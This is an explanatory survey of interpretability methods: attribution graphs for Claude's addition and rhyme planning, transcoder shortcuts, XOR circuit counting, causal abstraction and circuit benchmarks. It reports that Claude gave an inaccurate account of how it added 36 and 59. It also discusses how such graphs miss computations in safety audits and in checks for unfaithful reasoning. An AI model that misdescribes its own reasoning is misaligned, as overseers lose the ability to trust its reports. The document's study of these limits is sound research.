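By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

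### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows parallel routes to the answer. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92, which gives an estimate of the total. In another, a feature for "6 plus 9" activates features for sums that end in 5, which gives the last digit. Later features combine the estimate and the last digit into 95.

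The "6 plus 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why some such step is necessary. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. For any such feature $f$,

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. This holds for transcoder features and for single units in the original model.

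To test the graph, the researchers changed features in Claude itself. In the first two experiments below, they multiplied the features' activations by −1. In the third, Claude was predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959.

| Change | Normal answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the features for "ends in 6" | 95 | 98 |
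| Reverse the features for "ends in 9" | 95 | 91 |
| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" in the citation | 1995 | 1998 |

The first two changes altered only the last digit, and the features for the approximate size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Reversing the low-precision features produced the opposite pattern. The interventions therefore support the claim that separate routes handle the last digit and the size, but they are weaker evidence about the exact arithmetic. The 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9, but in the second experiment the model answered 91, while adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

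The graph also contradicts the model's own account. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

The graph may miss a simpler description of the same computation. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark presented evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a process like turning the hands of a clock. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, an August 2025 report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations, notes that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures into many separate features. A graph also shows only how the model adds one particular pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues partly overcame this limitation by comparing features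 on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections they found between these features made sense.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the line, combining features for rhyme and meaning only at the last word.

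In the graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. These features then promoted the word "rabbit" at the end of the line. The graph for the earlier word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which activated features for making a comparison. According to the graphs, Claude had represented possible last words before it began the line, and wrote the line to end with one of them.

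Interventions on Claude supported both parts of this account. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit", and it also changed the word "like". In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at each token in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the second line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

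The 70% result shows that features at the line break can control the ending, but not that Claude normally chooses its endings there. Many of the injected words didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model wrote a line ending in "green". Injections may also use activations well above a feature's usual range, so they resemble editing a fact into a layer that never stored it. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence because it removes a feature that was already active. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

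Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words or the model did not plan.

### Do other models plan at the line break?

Later work suggests that language models do not all share the planning site. In *What's the plan?* (2026), intervening at the line break changed the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 100 couplets, a Gemma sparse-autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" tended to be active at the end of the first line, including on the line break, but not on the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar Llama feature was not active on line breaks.

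*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which Ameisen co-authored, used transcoder graphs to examine rhyming in Qwen-3 models, including one with 14 billion parameters. The larger models had a recognisable rhyming circuit, but they began the second line with little planning. As the line neared its end, features for "near the end of a line" became active, and rhyming features then stayed active until the model produced the rhyme.

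*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a planning site. The coming rhyme must be decodable from a token's activations, and replacing those activations with ones from a run with a different target rhyme must redirect the output towards that rhyme. Because the replacement activations come from a real run, this test avoids the unnaturally strong injections of the original experiments.

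Even this test needs enough trials to detect an effect. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examined the line break in open models, had to rerun one experiment after a reviewer asked how large an effect it could detect. The rerun found a mechanism that the first version had missed. Reviewers also objected that testing one position after another, the kind of test that had singled out the line break in Claude, has a structural bias.

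### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The method falls short at several steps.

Some of the computation runs through error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues measure how much with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or words instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. One graph for the 18-layer model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so about 39% of the influence traced through the graph began at an error term. A version with per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

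The scores differ because losses multiply along a path. If each step loses a fifth of the input, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders score higher partly because their paths are shorter. In one of the worst cases, Claude refused a malware request written with jumbled letters and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

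Freezing attention also removes the explanation of why a head attends to a particular position. In the toy transformer that finds the difference between two numbers, a graph would show that the fetched number came from the first position, but not that the head attended there because a query matched a key. Similarly, Claude's graph for a text that ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" shows that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally" in the text. It omits the crucial step, that the model attended there because the earlier "Sally" also followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed Claude copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year.

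Graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer about a familiar name, it does so partly because these features were inactive.

Pruning and grouping discard more. For one acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The published diagrams are smaller still because the researchers chose the parts they found most interesting. They did not measure how much of the behaviour those parts account for.

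Grouping features into supernodes depends on human judgement about what the features mean. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all of them. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore combine features that differ in ways nobody has identified. They also mislabelled features in arithmetic, where they could check every pair of numbers. They had concluded from ordinary text examples that the "6 plus 9" feature detects sums ending in 5. Such mistakes are much harder to notice in features for refusals or deception.

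These gaps limit how useful a graph is in a safety audit. Lindsey and colleagues say their method might catch a problem by luck but would very likely miss important computations, so finding no problem should provide little reassurance.

### How far interventions can confirm a graph

Interventions on the original model are the main check on a graph, but part of the agreement is automatic. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The experimenter suppresses A by changing what it writes to the residual stream. With attention frozen, B must then fall by nearly the amount in the graph, because the edge from A to B was calculated from the same fixed weights. Only the effects on C and on the word really test the graph.

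The experimenters' choices also made confirmation more likely. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole supernodes, often had to reverse features rather than set them to zero to get a clear effect, and typically reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

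A broader test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72. This is good agreement, though some of it probably comes from the near-automatic effects on neighbouring features.

When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed more with each further layer, especially in size. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but if anything they matched the original model's effects slightly less well. The graphs are therefore more trustworthy for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

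### When a transcoder takes a shortcut

A transcoder can reproduce every output of a model and still use different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that answers a logical question about four inputs, each either 1 or −1. The answer is yes if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four units:

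$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Each pair that differs makes one of its two units equal to 1. The second layer adds all four units, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show no second step, although removing the connection between the real layers breaks the network. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps.

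The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. A feature that writes with a strength of 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty. The researchers propose adding up the lengths for each layer separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

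Shortcuts also escape the replacement score. The transcoder for the logical network leaves no reconstruction error, so its graph would score a perfect 1.

Whether this happens in real language models is less certain. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. But cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge a repeated signal into one early feature, which would also shift activity towards early layers.

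The two kinds of transcoder can produce different explanations of the same prompt. When Gemma completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell", the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Reversing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and in an invented licence it pushed the model towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The features can therefore influence the model on varied texts, but because they directly promote present-tense verbs, reversing them would favour forms such as "selling" whether or not the model normally relies on them here. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer graph could be the wrong one.

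Per-layer transcoders can also learn mechanisms that the original network doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU($x$) + ReLU(−$x$). Copies of one input, with three values of 1 and the rest 0, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole input, because training penalizes one active feature less than three. The original network processes that input the same way as any other.

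Olah nearly eliminated the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He presents this as a preliminary result and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real model, where many features share the same units. Comparing the two kinds of transcoder is still a useful check, but agreement between them doesn't prove that either is right.

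### Replications and newer graphs

Several groups have rebuilt the method. Anthropic released an open-source library by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, EleutherAI published another, and Goodfire used its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. In a joint report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath write that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, and that the graphs were generally sensible but had missing or uninterpretable pieces. By then, users of the website Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 graphs. The replications used small models, whose mechanisms the report calls less exciting than Claude's, and error terms often blocked the important circuits.

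The models are small partly because cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one on a single high-end H100 processor would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library meant to make this training easier to scale.

In the joint report's tests on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, cross-layer transcoders had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Further training of one GPT-2 transcoder reduced the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original model's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

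The biggest change to the graphs themselves is in how they handle attention. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both are sums of contributions from features, so the score splits into one term for each pair of features. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs. By August 2025, an extension of the original method traced attention. More recently, the research group OpenMOSS also replaced attention layers with sparse, interpretable components. Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that make a component attend where it does. This addresses the "Aunt Sally" problem directly, though replacing more of the model creates more places where the replacement can differ from the original.

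Human labelling remains common. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also processes images, and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically to reduce the manual work.

Other researchers use the graphs to detect bad reasoning rather than explain it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural differences between the graphs of correct and faulty reasoning steps. This could work even if the graphs are unfaithful, because it only requires faulty steps to leave a recognisable pattern. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs of selected sentences to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal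 computation. This check requires the graphs to represent that computation accurately, and a transcoder that skips a step could make faithful reasoning look unfaithful.

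## Networks whose mechanisms are known or can be searched exhaustively

Researchers could spot the cross-layer transcoder's shortcut because they had built the logical network themselves. When a trained network is very small, researchers can instead list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the usual tests. If several incompatible ones pass, the tests can't show which is right.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

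*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR (1 if the two inputs differ).

The circuit-first approach ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that gave the right answer for every input. It then searched for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The algorithm-first approach started from a formula for XOR and searched for groups of units that could represent its intermediate steps.

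The first approach yielded 85 perfect circuits with a total of 45,543 interpretations. The second approach tested only two formulas, but both fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

A hand-built network with four hidden units shows how two circuits can both pass. Its first two units are A and B from the toy transformer:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),\quad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x),\quad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y),\quad D=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1).$$

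The network answers 1 if $A+B+C-2D$ is above ½, and 0 otherwise.

| $x, y$ | A | B | C | D | A + B | C − 2D | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit of A and B checks whether only $x$ is 1 or only $y$ is 1. The circuit of C and D counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. The two circuits share no units, and each gives the right answer for all four inputs. Four larger sets of units also do this, so six of the 15 possible sets are perfect circuits.

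But the figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. In one of them, two early units compute NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), and a later unit computes the OR of the two. In another, the later unit copies the NAND. These two descriptions of the later unit would give different outputs only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which no input produces. If we merge interpretations that give every unit the same truth value on every input, 6 of the 24 remain, so the explanation is still not unique.

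The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Both figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

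Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this. In the four-unit network, the two smallest circuits are the same size.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. It requires that intervening on a step of the proposed algorithm changes the result in the same way as intervening on the corresponding part of the network.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, illustrate this with addition. The school method adds 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 and gets 42. If we replace the carry with its value from 30 + 47, which is 0, the method gives 32. Researchers then patch the part of the model that supposedly holds the carry, using its activations from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the two interventions match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which they do:

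$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal D}\mathbf 1\big[\mathcal A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)=\mathcal N_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the input being processed, $s$ is the input that supplies the replacement, $v$ is a step of the algorithm $\mathcal A$, and $h$ is the matching part of the network $\mathcal N$.

This measure catches an error that the circuit test misses. Suppose someone proposes that the four-unit network works by checking "only $x$" and "only $y$", with A as the first check. For the input 1, 0, setting that check to 0 makes the algorithm output 0. But setting A to 0 in the network leaves both C and the output at 1. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the two outputs match in 13, or 81%. However, the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found all scored 100%, so the stricter standard doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either.

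In large models, a step of an algorithm may correspond to a combination of units. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the standard empty. With unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

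- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and select an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The network need not contain the algorithm, because the map does. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

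The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested them in experiments. They used Pythia models and the task of naming a recipient. Their proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the two names appear. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every tested size with 100% accuracy.

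The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability as training progressed, as one would want. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction for features that researchers have reason to think are linear. But there is good evidence that some features aren't linear, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

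Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard than restricting it to be linear. Unlike that restriction, the test needs no assumption about how networks encode information. The nonlinear map did poorly on sentences with names absent from its training data, a problem that an ordinary test set of new sentences with familiar names had not exposed.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises the separate objection that the definition is all-or-nothing, although most real explanations are partial. The paper suggests measuring distances between activations instead.

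### Methods tested on planted mechanisms

When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, they know what an explanation of that network should find. Tracr, by David Lindner and colleagues, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench, from 2024, is a set of networks with known circuits for simple tasks. Mueller and colleagues followed InterpBench's approach for their benchmark, MIB, and trained a network to name the recipient in a sentence through a circuit they had chosen.

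For this network, they scored each method by the probability that it ranks a planted connection above one outside the circuit. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they kept only the highest-ranked connections and replaced the others. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

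where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If these have preferences of 4 and −4, a circuit with a preference of 2 has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75, and its distance from the full model is 0.25. The last two columns average this distance over circuits of many sizes.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) |
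|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, values from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
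| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues recommend averaging gradients over inputs, which did best across all the ordinary models and tasks but only tied with a method that never intervenes on the planted circuit. Exact patching, which attribution patching approximates, came first on GPT-2 Small but did worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave it too few examples because it is so slow, and note that testing connections one at a time may not predict their joint effect. One planted network isn't enough to rank the methods, but it does show that reproducing a model's behaviour is different from recovering its circuit.

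A second part of MIB tests how well methods find the steps of a proposed algorithm. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers.

| Method | Position of the right option (Gemma-2) | Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | Carried 1 in addition (Llama-3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected single units | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
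| Whole layer | 44 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it fits its directions to the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders lack this advantage, but their features were no better than single units, which also lack it.

Nobody built a known mechanism into these models, so a low score can mean either that the method failed or that the model doesn't use the proposed step. For example, the models may not use a carried 1 when they add. Every method scored at chance when looking for it in Gemma-2, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable. The attribution graph for Claude's addition of 36 and 59 didn't show the school method of carrying the 1 either.

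### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) derived three tests from what an ideal circuit should do and used them to test six published circuits. Two of the circuits were compiled with Tracr, and researchers had found the other four in trained transformers.

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The probability must be within 0.1 of one half.
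2. Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of the rest should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
3. Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Copying a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
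| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is very strict. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails because it never outperforms the model, even though the difference hardly matters. Passing means only that the test found no violation in the data, so a circuit can pass more easily when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss real violations.

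The circuits did better on easier tests. All four discovered circuits matched their models more closely than random circuits did, and the two that failed every harder test still beat random circuits containing 90% of the model, so the discovered circuits clearly capture something real. But Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the year circuit and a fifth of those in the recipient circuit without making either less faithful, so neither is the smallest circuit that works.

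### Alternative circuits in language models

Every subset of a small group of units in a language model can be tested, even though the full model has too many circuits to list. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and tested all 4,096 subsets by patching in activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate name (Simba in this example).

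In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate name, while patching 12 random units never did. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four to eight units were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no units in common could each change the preferred answer.

These sets are probably not rival mechanisms like the two circuits for XOR, because the units' effects were nearly additive. Suppose ten units each lower the model's preference for the right answer by 1. If the preference is 3.5, any four units can reverse it, so many pairs of sets don't overlap. If it is 6.5, reversing it takes seven units, and any two sets of seven overlap. This fits the finding that non-overlapping sets were common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between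 unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a successful ablation may reveal little. Zeroing 12 units lowered a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, zeroing random units had no effect, and the result held for new questions. But replacing the 12 units' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. These activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the units carried information about any particular city.

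*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, circuits found from varied inputs differed in structure but were interchangeable in function.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task but overlapped heavily between unrelated tasks, because they shared most of their feed-forward layers. Circuits made of single units were specific to a task but inconsistent within it.

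### One true mechanism, or a model for a purpose

Much of the field assumes that a network has one true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers routinely write of discovering "the circuit" for a task. This realist view can account well for the XOR example. Both routes run whenever the four-unit network processes an input, so on this view the two circuits are halves of one mechanism, and describing either one is wrong only if it is presented as complete.

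The pragmatic view treats an explanation as a simplified model, to be judged by the questions it answers. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux co-wrote, develops this view by defining an interpretability task in three parts:

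1. The questions that the explanation should answer, with a probability distribution $\mu$ that gives more weight to the important ones.
2. The admissible explanations $\mathcal E$, such as circuits or linear probes.
3. An error measure $D$, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's.

The expected error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(N),S_e(q))\big],$$

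where $q(N)$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network $N$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that the researchers have declared irrelevant in advance.

For the four-unit network, suppose the questions are what it outputs for each of the four inputs, the explanations are sets of hidden units, and the error is the share of wrong answers. Six sets then make no errors, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose we also ask what the network outputs without A and B, and what it outputs without C and D. It still computes XOR in both cases. The circuit of A and B gets the first added question wrong because nothing is left of it, and the circuit of C and D gets the second wrong for the same reason. The three intermediate sets each get one of the two wrong,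 so only the full set of four units still makes no errors.

When a network has several sufficient routes, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more informative interventions. When too many flexible explanations fit the same data, it recommends restricting which explanations are admissible. Allowing only linear alignment maps is one such restriction. Gauderis and colleagues add a rule for choosing the explanation with the shortest description among those that are faithful enough. In the XOR example, this rule can't decide between the two small circuits if the questions concern only outputs, and it isn't needed once the two extra questions have excluded both.

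Under this form of pragmatism, some explanations are still better than others, because once researchers have fixed the three parts, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error. Realists and pragmatists disagree about whether some set of questions is the right one regardless of purpose. A realist could require correct answers about every possible intervention, but in the XOR example two such questions ruled out every explanation smaller than the full hidden layer. For a large model, an explanation that complete would be far too big to understand, since people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts.
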